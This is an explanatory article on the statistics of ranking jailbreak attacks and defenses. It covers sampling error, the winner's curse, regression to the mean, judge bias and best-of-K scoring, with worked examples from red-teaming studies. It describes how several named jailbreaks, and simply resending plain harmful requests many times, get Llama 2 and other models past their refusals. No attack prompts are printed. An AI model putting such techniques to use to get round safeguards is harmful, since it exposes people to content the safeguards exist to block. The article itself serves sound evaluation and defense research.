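# The winner's curse and regression to the mean in rankings of red-teaming methods

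## How red-teaming methods are ranked and why the top score tends to be too high

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system behave in ways it should not, to find its weaknesses. The system under attack is called the target model. An attack is a method for getting past the target's safeguards. The best-known kind, the jailbreak, gets a model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. A defense is anything a developer adds to stop attacks, such as extra safety training or a filter on incoming requests. After each attempt, a judge decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that searches for certain words, or another language model.

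Testers report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the judge decided that the attack had succeeded. An attack that succeeds on 62 of 100 harmful requests has an ASR of 62%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts goals reached and not individual attacks. A tester may send fifty variants of one request and still score that request once. The ASR also depends on the whole test setup, not only on the attack or the defense. In *ACEA* (2026), an arena that sets attackers against defenses, the same weak defense setup let through no attacks on one target and 70% of them on another.

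### Who uses the rankings

Chouldechova and colleagues list the claims that people base on ASRs: that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a mitigation made a system safer, that one attack is better than its rivals. People use each kind of claim to make decisions. A developer wants the strongest available attack for testing its next model. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns by self-play and calls it state of the art, based on a comparison with human red-teamers and with other frontier models prompted to attack. Companies that build applications on AI agents can buy red teaming as a service, and *GreyZone* (2026), which is accompanied by a public leaderboard, compares four such services on 46 attack scenarios in ten applications. Benchmark builders have to decide which attacks to include, and MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, wants that choice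 to be based on evidence. The research organisation FAR.AI ranks developers' safeguards instead of attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a way past them costs from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model.

Some rankings never appear on a leaderboard. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compared saved versions of an attacking model and kept those with the highest mean attack success rate on a validation set. When a paper presents a single attack, that attack may have been the top scorer among several whose results were never reported.

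### The error in a single measured rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give an invented example in which a new attack scores 65% and an older one 40%. The scores accurately describe that test, but the claim that the new attack is better also concerns requests and runs that nobody tested. It is a claim about true rates, meaning the success rates the two attacks would show over unlimited requests and runs of the same kind. A measured attack success rate (ASR) estimates the true rate, and the difference between the two that comes from finite testing is called sampling error.

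The usual size of that error has a simple formula. Write p for the true rate and n for the number of requests, each tried once. Every request yields a 1 or a 0, with variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root of what remains is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true success rate p is 50%, 100 requests give a standard error of 5 percentage points, so about two measurements in three land between 45% and 55%. With 400 requests, the standard error would be 2.5 points. With 46 scenarios, the size of *GreyZone*, it would be 7.4 points for a service with the same true success rate.

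### Why the highest of several scores is too high

A single method's measured rate is right on average, but the highest of several measured rates tends to be too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, drawing on a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University. Call the method with the highest measured score the winner, and the method with the highest true rate the best. The winner's measured score is at least as high as the best method's measured score, which on average equals the best method's true rate. The winner's own true rate can be no higher than that. So the winning score is, on average, at least as high as the winner's true rate, and it is higher whenever chance could change which method comes first. The proof assumes only that each score, taken by itself, is right on average, so it holds even if the errors are not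 independent or don't follow a bell curve.

The size of the effect is easiest to see when all the attacks are equally effective. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 requests, each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.7 points here, so the top score averages about 58%. If the attack with that score is tested again on 100 fresh requests, it will score 50% on average. In roughly one in four such comparisons, at least one attack scores 60% or more.

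The top score's overstatement grows as more methods are compared, but each added method increases it by less. In the figures Ben-Haim reproduces, the overstatement is 0.56 standard errors with two equally good options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives 1.77 for sixteen.

The top score overstates the winner's true rate by less when the methods really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated this effect for three options with evenly spaced true values in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced figures in their original article that a simulation error had made too low. To apply their results to ASR, suppose three attacks have true rates of 45%, 50% and 55%, each measured with a standard error of 5 points. The top score then overstates the winner's true rate by 2.7 points on average, and the best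 attack ranks first 73% of the time. If the true rates are 40%, 50% and 60%, the overstatement falls to about 1 point and the best attack ranks first 92% of the time. The original article's figure for the overstatement in the first case was less than half the corrected figure.

Errors that all the methods share also do less harm. Most studies run every attack on the same requests, so an unusually easy batch raises all the scores together without favoring any one attack. Hu and Tang separate the two kinds of error in experiments where language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best. In those experiments, between 44% and 60% of the error variance was particular to each candidate. If half the error variance in the ten-attack example were common to all ten, the expected overstatement would fall from 7.7 points to about 5.4. That is a reason to test every attack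 on the same requests, though 5.4 points would still be enough to make one attack look convincingly better than the others when it isn't.

The last way to reduce the overstatement is to test with more requests. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove that among equally good competitors the overstatement falls with the square root of the number of test items, so halving it takes four times as many items. It can still matter on fairly large tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a language-model leaderboard with 500 software-engineering tasks, 173 models had entered and two tied for the lead at 79.2%. They estimate that 0.9 points of that score came from selection, which is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Many comparisons of attacks use far fewer than 500 requests.

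### The winner's curse, in auctions and in statistics

The name for this overstatement, the winner's curse, comes from the oil business. The magazine AAPG Explorer traces it to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells their reasoning. Several companies bid for the drilling rights to one tract of land, which is worth the same to whoever gets it. Their experts' estimates of its value are correct on average, but some are too high and others too low. The company with the most inflated estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. A later mathematical model in *On Competitive Bidding* supports the hypothesis and extends it well beyond oil leases.

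Thaler also describes a classroom version in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 sealed-bid auctions, selling business students jars of coins and small objects worth $8 per jar. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, which shows that the winner can be too optimistic even when the group's average estimate is too low.

In the statistical sense that matters for red teaming, the winner's curse is an upward bias in the winner's observed performance. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) notes that this bias arises especially when there are many close competitors. The top score is too high on average even if every tester is competent and honest. The usual confidence interval around that score is also invalid, because it is valid only for a method picked before anyone saw the results. In an auction, the curse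 is instead a loss that a bidder brings on by failing to allow for what winning implies, and Thaler notes that it cannot occur if all bidders are rational.

Geneticists use "winner's curse" in the same sense for studies that search the genome for variants linked to a trait, where effects tend to shrink on replication. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* distinguishes the bias from ranking many variants from the bias from reporting only those that pass a threshold. Red teaming has both, since a new attack gets attention mainly if it beats the old record. A threshold can cause bias even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang consider a change that truly makes results worse by one standard error but is accepted if it measures as a gain. If the standard error is 5 points, this is like testing an attack that is truly 5 points worse than the current leader.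 The attack passes about one time in six, and when it does, the test overstates it by 7.6 points on average.

### Regression to the mean and reliability

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases picked for extreme scores to score closer to the average when measured again. The English scientist Francis Galton noticed it first in seeds and then in people. In his 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, he compared the heights of 930 adult children with the average heights of their parents, after scaling up the women's heights to match the men's. The children of unusually tall or short parents were two-thirds as far from the population average as their parents were, so parents 3 inches above average had children about 2 inches above average.

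*Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (Senn, 2011) makes the central point that regression to the mean is a statistical effect, not a genetic one. Unusually tall children have parents who are, on average, closer to the mean than they are. Galton's explanation, that inheritance from more distant and more ordinary ancestors dilutes the parents' contribution, cannot account for this. Senn simulated blood pressure readings for 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between and a correlation of just under 0.8. The average of the whole group hardly changed. Among the 285 people with high readings on the first occasion, the average fell by more than 2 mmHg, so a doctor who called back only those people would have seen a false improvement.

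How far scores fall back depends on their reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects true differences and not error. Psychologists treat a measured score as a true score plus an error, and *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* explains the consequence. People who score above average are more likely than not to have had errors in their favour, so their true scores tend to lie nearer the mean, and the pull is stronger for extreme scores and for unreliable tests. When both true scores and errors follow a normal distribution, the expected score on a re-test is

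mean + reliability × (first score − mean)

A score repeats exactly at a reliability of 1 and falls all the way back to the mean at 0. The ten equal attacks have a reliability of 0 because their true rates are the same, so every difference between their scores is error. If the true rates differ, part of the lead remains. The table extends the example to ten attacks drawn from a field with an average true rate of 50%, keeping the standard error at 5 points.

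| Standard deviation of true rates | Reliability | Expected top score | Expected score of the same attack on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 57.7% | 50.0% |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 60.9% | 55.4% |
| 10 points | 0.8 | 67.2% | 63.8% |

In the middle row, half of the top attack's lead over the average is real. The top attack is still the best single guess at the strongest one, because all ten had the same standard error. Low reliability distorts the top score more than it affects which attack to choose.

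The winner's curse and regression to the mean are closely related, and Hu and Tang describe the excess in the selected candidate's score as regression to the mean. The winner's curse refers to the gap between the top method's score and its true rate, which exists even if nobody repeats the test. Regression to the mean appears when the test is repeated, and it affects every group picked for extreme scores, including the worst. Shrinkage estimates the gap from the reliability of the scores and subtracts it, which pulls noisy scores toward the group average.

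### For defenses, the error runs the other way

The top-ranked attack has the highest attack success rate (ASR), and the top-ranked defense has the lowest. Picking the lowest of several noisy scores favors those that are low by chance, so the winning defense looks safer than it is. Similarly, Xu and colleagues find that when equally good models are ranked on a leaderboard, scores near the top are too high and scores near the bottom are too low.

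Suppose that ten defenses all let through 20% of attacks and testers try 100 attacks on each. The standard error is 4 points, and the lowest of the ten scores will average about 14%. A company that installs the winner will expect about 14 of every 100 attacks to succeed, when the true rate is 20. The winner's curse therefore understates the danger when defenses are ranked, which is worse for anyone who relies on the defense than overstating it, as happens when attacks are ranked.

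A defense can also record an ASR of zero by chance. If ten strong defenses each have a true ASR of 3%, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them stops all 100 attacks. In *ACEA*, three runs of one weak defense setup against the same target gave ASRs of 20%, 0% and 20%, so a tester who had made only the second run would have reported complete protection. The standard error formula doesn't show this uncertainty, because it gives an error of zero when the measured rate is zero. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, instead uses the Wilson score interval, which works better near 0 and 1. For no successes in 100 requests, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. Even that range is too optimistic for a defense chosen because it scored zero.

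### Four reasons why a top score can fall

A leading method may do worse the second time for several reasons, but selecting methods by their scores guarantees that chance is one of them. Testers can recognise its effect by repeating the whole ranking under the same conditions, because the methods at the bottom will improve while those at the top decline. If they retest only the leaders, they miss the improvement at the bottom. *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments* warns of this problem in gene research, where laboratories often re-measure only their top-ranked genes, and recommends sampling from the entire range.

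The definition of success may also have changed between the two tests. Some studies give an attack one try per request, while others use best-of-K scoring, which counts a request as a success if any of K tries succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing these two kinds of score is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Testing more requests will not remove the difference, because the two scores estimate different true rates.

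Judges make more mistakes on some attacks than on others. They can count garbled or invented answers as successes when a careful reader would not, which inflates the scores of attacks that tend to produce such answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the leading attack changes with the judging procedure. Choosing the top-scoring attack makes the problem worse, because an attack can reach the top through a lenient judge as easily as through a lucky sample. Testing on more requests with the same judge reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the judge's bias.

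Stronger testing mostly affects defenses. A low ASR may accurately show how a defense fared against the attacks tried, but still be a poor guide to what a more capable attacker would achieve. FAR.AI bases its leaderboard's headline figures on low-effort attackers. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks (single attacks that work across many requests) about tenfold for some models.

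Two published figures for the same method often differ in several of these ways at once, so testers can't tell from the size of the drop which one caused it. To isolate the effect of chance, they have to repeat the identical procedure on new requests. They can isolate the effect of the judge by having someone else score the old responses.

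## Eight attacks on fifty requests: how much of the lead is chance

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, released in October 2026, Leon Tu Nguyen and four colleagues ran eight jailbreaks against three language models and scored the results in three ways. They did not repeat the full experiment, and they do not claim that any difference in the results is statistically significant. Their main table has enough numbers to work out how much of the ranking could be due to chance.

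### The design and the main results

The target models were Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, all small models whose weights anyone can download. The test used the same 50 harmful requests for every attack and model. Other researchers had selected them from AdvBench, an early collection of such requests, to remove duplicates. Some still overlap, as three ask for help breaking into government databases and three concern homemade explosives. The test therefore provides somewhat less evidence than 50 independent requests would.

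Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gives each response a risk score and counts scores above 0.5 as successes. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, that follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a published method for judging jailbreaks. It scores a refusal 0. It rates how specific and how convincing any other response is, each from 1 to 5, then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. An average above 0.5 counts as a success.

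The table gives each attack's ASR over all three target models under each judge. For the StrongREJECT-style judge, it also gives the number of successes out of 50 on each model.

| Attack | Final responses per request | Keywords, all models | Classifier, all models | StrongREJECT-style, Llama 2 | StrongREJECT-style, Vicuna | StrongREJECT-style, Qwen3 | StrongREJECT-style, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
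| PAP | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 11 | 50 | 18 | 52.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 15 | 16 | 25 | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 0 | 32 | 23 | 36.7% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 9 | 17 | 14 | 26.7% |
| Rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 0 | 32 | 2 | 22.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 4 | 17 | 10 | 20.7% |
| In-context attack | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0 | 22 | 1 | 15.3% |
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.7% |
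| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8.0% |

### A four-point lead on one model

On Qwen3, under the StrongREJECT-style judge, DeepInception comes first with 25 successes out of 50 and AutoDAN second with 23, or 50% against 46%. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two independent scores:

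√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

On Qwen3, DeepInception's success rate is 4 points higher than AutoDAN's, and the standard error of that difference is 10 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so DeepInception's true rate could be anywhere from 16 points below AutoDAN's to 24 points above it. Two equally good attacks, tested on separate sets of 50 requests, would differ by 8 points on average, which is twice the observed gap.

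These intervals rely on errors following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. PAP's perfect score on Vicuna has the same problem as a score of zero, and its Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian calculation, which treats every true rate as equally likely at first and then updates on the results. It can give the probability that one attack is better than another, which is about 65% for DeepInception over AutoDAN on Qwen3.

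Treating the two scores as independent wastes information, because both attacks faced the same requests. In a paired comparison, the tester subtracts one attack's result from the other's on each request and works out the standard error of those differences. Errors that the two attacks share then cancel out. In Miller's formula, r is the correlation between the two attacks' results across requests:

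√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

If DeepInception's and AutoDAN's results on the same requests had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their scores would fall from 10 points to 7. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 when the two scores are similar. But those models were answering ordinary test questions, and the results of two attacks that work differently may be less correlated.

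A paired comparison needs the result of each attack on each request. The published table has only totals, but they limit what such a comparison could show. Only the requests on which exactly one of the two attacks succeeded are evidence of which is better. The best case for DeepInception is that AutoDAN's 23 successes all fall among DeepInception's 25. The attacks would then differ on two requests, and DeepInception would have succeeded on both. Two equally good attacks would split two such requests 2–0, in one direction or the other, half the time. Any other overlap makes the evidence weaker, so request-level results could not show that the lead is reliable.

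PAP came third on Qwen3 with 18 successes, and how easily chance could explain its gap from DeepInception's 25 depends on which requests each attack succeeded on. If all 18 were among DeepInception's 25, DeepInception would lead 7–0 on the requests where only one attack succeeded, and equally good attacks would produce a split that uneven only 1.6% of the time. If the two attacks never succeeded on the same request, the split would be 25–18, and equally good attacks would produce one at least that uneven more than a third of the time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers keep request-level results for this reason.

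Testers can also cut the error by averaging several answers to each request. Miller considers a case where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from zero to one. Two answers per question reduce the variance of a score by a third and six reduce it by five-ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For a coding test of 164 questions, Wang puts the smallest significant gap at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. This works only if the tester averages the answers, because best-of-K scoring measures whether any of the K answers succeeds.

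### How uncertain the ranks are

An attack's rank is usually less certain than its score because the rank also depends on the errors in every other attack's score. Over all three models, DeepInception has one more success out of 150 than AutoDAN. Two more successes for AutoDAN would raise its ASR by only 1.3 percentage points, but would move it from third place to second.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how to build a confidence interval for a rank. The tester compares an attack with each of its rivals. The attack's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of attacks minus the number that are significantly worse. If none of the differences is significant, the interval covers the whole ranking.

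Eight attacks make 28 pairs to compare, so testers need a stricter standard of significance. If all eight were equally good, tests at the usual 5% level would find 1.4 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows the effect with six language models that answered the same 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs looked significantly different, and three of those remained so after a correction for the number of comparisons. Even with that many questions, the leader's margin over second place was only about one standard error.

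With independent comparisons and a standard correction (Holm's method), this procedure shows DeepInception to be significantly better on Qwen3 than four attacks: PAIR, rewriting, the in-context attack and low-resource languages. No attack is significantly better than DeepInception, so it could rank anywhere from first to fourth, as could AutoDAN. PAP and GCG could each rank anywhere from first to fifth. Any of these four could therefore be the strongest attack on Qwen3, even though GCG's score of 28% is barely more than half of DeepInception's.

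Wide intervals are common in the middle of other rankings too. In a worked example from *csranks* (2024), which describes software for calculating such intervals, the United Kingdom ranks 13th in mathematics on PISA, an international test of school pupils, with a 95% interval from 7th to 23rd. The intervals for Mexico and Chile each cover only two places, so a rank can be quite secure where the scores around it are far apart. Adding entries tends to make ranks less certain. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) ranked American local areas by children's chances of moving up the income scale. The ranks of the 50 most populous areas were fairly precise, but the ranking became much less informative when it included every area.

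### PAP's overall lead, and which models it is about

Over all three models, PAP has 79 successes out of 150 and DeepInception has 56. The lead is 15.3 percentage points, or 2.7 times its standard error of 5.7. Two equally good attacks would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. By the usual standard, that would be enough to conclude that PAP is the better attack.

PAP trails DeepInception by 8 points on Llama 2 and by 14 on Qwen3, but leads by 68 on Vicuna. Without Vicuna, DeepInception would lead by 40 successes to 29.

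Whether PAP's lead is real therefore depends on which models the claim covers. If it covers only these three, chance enters only through the requests and the responses. Calculating the error within each model and combining the results gives a standard error of 4.9 points, so PAP's lead is 3.1 standard errors, slightly more than before. This standard error is a little too small, because the same 50 requests appear three times. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. A tester with request-level results could avoid the problem by first averaging each request's difference over the three models.

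If the claim is about models like these in general, the three models are a sample, and they give only three observations of the difference between the attacks: −8, +68 and −14 points. Their mean is still 15.3, but their standard deviation is 45.7. Dividing that by √3 gives a standard error of 26.4 points, so PAP's lead shrinks to 0.6 standard errors. With so few observations, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors, or 114 points, each way. It runs from about −98 to +129 points, which includes almost every possible difference, since two success rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

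The two calculations fit into one formula. Write M for the number of target models and n for the number of requests per model. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true difference from one model to another, and σ² the variance of the difference on a single request. If results on different models are otherwise independent, then

SE² = τ²/M + σ²/(M × n)

The standard error for a claim about fixed models includes only the second term, which testers can make as small as they like by adding requests. The first term shrinks only if they add models, and here it alone would keep the standard error at about 26 points even with unlimited requests.

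The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 in experiments with words, and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. One experimenter might pick some nouns and verbs at random and test whether people do better on nouns, while another picks different words and tests whether people do better on verbs. Both may find statistical support if each treats the chosen words as if they were the whole language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies Clark's argument to language models.

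Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes the same distinction for language models used as judges. In a simulated example with three such models, the reliability of the scores is 0.98 for claims about only those three and 0.93 for claims about capable models in general. Kishore warns that three models are too few to estimate how much models vary. In the example, the estimated variance between models in how severely they score is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The standard error of 26 points for PAP's lead is rough for the same reason.

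The choice of what to treat as a sample can change how certain a ranking is, even with a lot of data. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the instructions. They could tell the models apart clearly when they treated every answer as a separate observation. But when they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, any of three models could have ranked fourth, even though the average scores were the same.

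Larger studies also find that the ranking of attacks changes from model to model, though the Vicuna result could still be a fluke. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attacks on ten models. LLM-Adaptive led or tied for the lead on six of them, with success rates above 90%, and scored zero on three others. ReNeLLM had the highest average, about 5 points ahead of ActorBreaker, but on one model it scored 0% and ActorBreaker scored 73%. If we treat the ten models as a sample from a larger set, the 5-point lead has a standard error of almost 10 points.

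*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested attacks on 100 requests and six models, giving attacks of the same type equal numbers of queries. Unequal numbers of tries therefore can't explain why attacks of the same type changed order from one model to another. Adaptive scored 2% on Llama 2 and DSN scored 97%, but on Llama 3 Adaptive scored 100% and DSN 30%. Adaptive finished 4 points ahead on average, with a standard error of 23 points if the six models are treated as a sample from a larger population of models. Some orderings were consistent, with SeqBreak scoring at least as high as Flip on all six models.

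A team testing Vicuna has good reason to start with PAP, but these results give little reason to prefer it to DeepInception for a model that doesn't exist yet. Even the wider calculation, which covers new models, assumes that they resemble the three tested. Nguyen and colleagues caution that three small open-weight models can't establish how the findings would carry over to deployed systems.

### Differences too large for chance

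Low-resource language attacks rank first under keyword matching, with an ASR of 96.0%, and last under the StrongREJECT-style judge, with 2.7%. The drop is 90 points on Llama 2, 94 on Vicuna and 96 on Qwen3. Treating the three models as a sample gives an average drop of 93 points, plus or minus 8. The calculation that eliminated PAP's lead has little effect on this difference, because the drop is similar on all three models.

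Chance in the choice of requests cannot explain it either. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, all three judges worked from the same set of responses, although they could pick different ones when an attack had produced several. The paper also reports a manual reading of the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step chose for the low-resource language attacks. In 31 of them, the model translated the request back into English instead of answering it. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

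The rest of the ranking also changes with the judge. PAP is seventh of eight under keyword matching and first under the StrongREJECT-style judge. DeepInception has no successes under the classifier and 56 under the StrongREJECT-style judge, while low-resource languages go from 94 to 4, so neither judge is consistently stricter than the other. The study has no independent human labels to establish which judge is right. PAP's first place may also be biased, because Qwen3-30B both wrote PAP's prompts and judged the responses to them.

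Testing more requests would make the error bars more misleading. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports simulations in which ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often as the number of test items grows, because the intervals narrow but the error from the choice of judge and prompt does not shrink.

Changing the number of tries also changed the ranking. In the main test on Vicuna, rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%, against 32% for DeepInception with a single response. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed both attacks at most five responses per request, which cut rewriting to a single search. Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The gap shifted by 82 points, from a 32-point lead for rewriting to a 50-point lead for DeepInception, which is more than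 six standard errors. The experiment can't separate the effects of fewer responses and fewer searches, and it covers only one model.

PAP's lead is also doubtful, even as a claim about these three models, because PAP had five responses per request in the main test and DeepInception had one. Giving DeepInception five responses per request on Vicuna raises its successes there from 16 to 33 and its total from 56 to 73. PAP's overall lead then falls from 15.3 percentage points to 4, even though DeepInception still has only one response per request on the other two models.

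In a last experiment, the researchers used no attack and sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 in its original wording 100 times, at their software's default randomness setting. They counted a request as a success if the response selected from the 100 passed the judge or, under keyword matching, if any response passed. The ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. One author read the responses informally and estimated a success rate of about 42%.

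With one response per request, the same unaltered requests had scored 0% on Llama 2 under all three judges. DeepInception, the best of the eight attacks on that model, scored 30% under the StrongREJECT-style judge, so sending each unaltered request 100 times did better than any of the attacks.

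## 392 tries and 36 settings: how extra chances make a winner

Under best-of-K scoring, a method with more tries scores higher even if no single try is more effective. This is how unaltered requests, sent 100 times each, outdid all eight attacks on Llama 2. Trying several settings, the values of a method's adjustable parameters, can also raise its reported score. A tester who runs an attack at 36 settings and reports the highest score gives it 36 chances at a high score.

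Both numbers are maximums, but they behave differently on a re-test. In best-of-K scoring, the tester tries each request K times and keeps the best result. Repeating this on new requests will give about the same ASR on average. When a tester instead picks the setting with the highest finished score, that setting tends to do worse on new requests. Papers on jailbreaks blur this distinction. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a comparison of 17 jailbreaks uses "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds, while the paper introducing the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the score of the single best variant.

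### A 58-point lead, with 392 tries against one

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their attack, generation exploitation, with GCG on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Generation exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the published description how many tries each attack had. Generation exploitation varies how randomly the model picks its words. Huang's team used 49 sampling settings and drew eight responses at each, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge. GCG adjusted its attack on each request over 500 steps, but the target model gave only one response to the final version.

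Chance can't explain the 58-point gap between 89% and 31%. If each rate came from 100 requests, the gap would be about ten standard errors and would probably appear again in a second test with the same numbers of tries. But 89% is the share of requests on which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 31% is based on a single response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the comparison more even by giving GCG 392 tries too, using 392 of the 500 versions of the attack that it produced for each request.

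### The arithmetic of K tries

Suppose that each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 60% in 90 tries and 98% in 392. If every request were equally hard, a success rate of 0.56% per try would be enough to reach 89% in 392 tries. GCG's 31% success rate from a single response is about 55 times that per-try rate.

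In practice, some requests are much harder than others, so the ASR is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over requests with different values of p. Extra tries add little for requests that already succeed most of the time or almost never succeed. The average therefore rises more slowly than it would if every request had the average p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests. For any one request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over all the requests, that chance usually shrank much more slowly, following a power law, because a few requests had tiny chances of success. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, for which every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries.

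A test by the security firm Gray Swan shows how much the number of attempts matters. It used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks got past Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Extrapolating this way would have greatly overstated the danger at 100 attempts, but a tester who stopped at one attempt would have missed most of it.

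### A flat one-try rate and a rising best-of-49

Huang's team had concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of the original 49 settings, and at two settings with more random sampling. They could then calculate a one-try ASR and a best-of-49 ASR for each setting. On the larger Llama 2 model, the one-try ASR stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 ASR rose as sampling became more random.

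The average can stay the same while best-of-49 rises, because best-of-49 also depends on how evenly success is spread across requests. Take 100 requests with an average one-try success rate of 20%. If 20 of them always succeed and the other 80 never do, 49 tries still give an ASR of 20%. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, 49 tries give an ASR of almost 100%. Making the sampling more random shifted the model from the first pattern toward the second. Many requests that had practically no chance of success gained a small chance, while many others became less likely to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high scores came from combining random sampling with many tries, not from sampling settings that were more effective in themselves.

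With one response per request, GCG might well have won, since its 31% is higher than the roughly 20% a typical sampling setting achieved. But these figures come from separate experiments, and counting only responses leaves out the 500 steps of computation GCG needed for each request.

### Plain requests need the same number of tries

The comparison of 17 jailbreaks gave each attack about 50 tries per request, but its baseline was one response to each unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 tries as well. They used the study's 160 requests, a smaller Llama 2 model and a very random sampling setting, and got an ASR of 83%, compared with the 31% originally reported for one response. The original study's best jailbreak on that model scored 88%, plus or minus 4 points, and most of the others scored below 60%. Repeating the unaltered request therefore did about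 as well as the best jailbreak and better than most.

The match is approximate because the two studies used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree in most cases. The 83% is also a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, because many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Of the ten about political activities, complying with only one would clearly have broken the developer's rules. The figure still works as a baseline for the jailbreaks because they were scored on the same requests.

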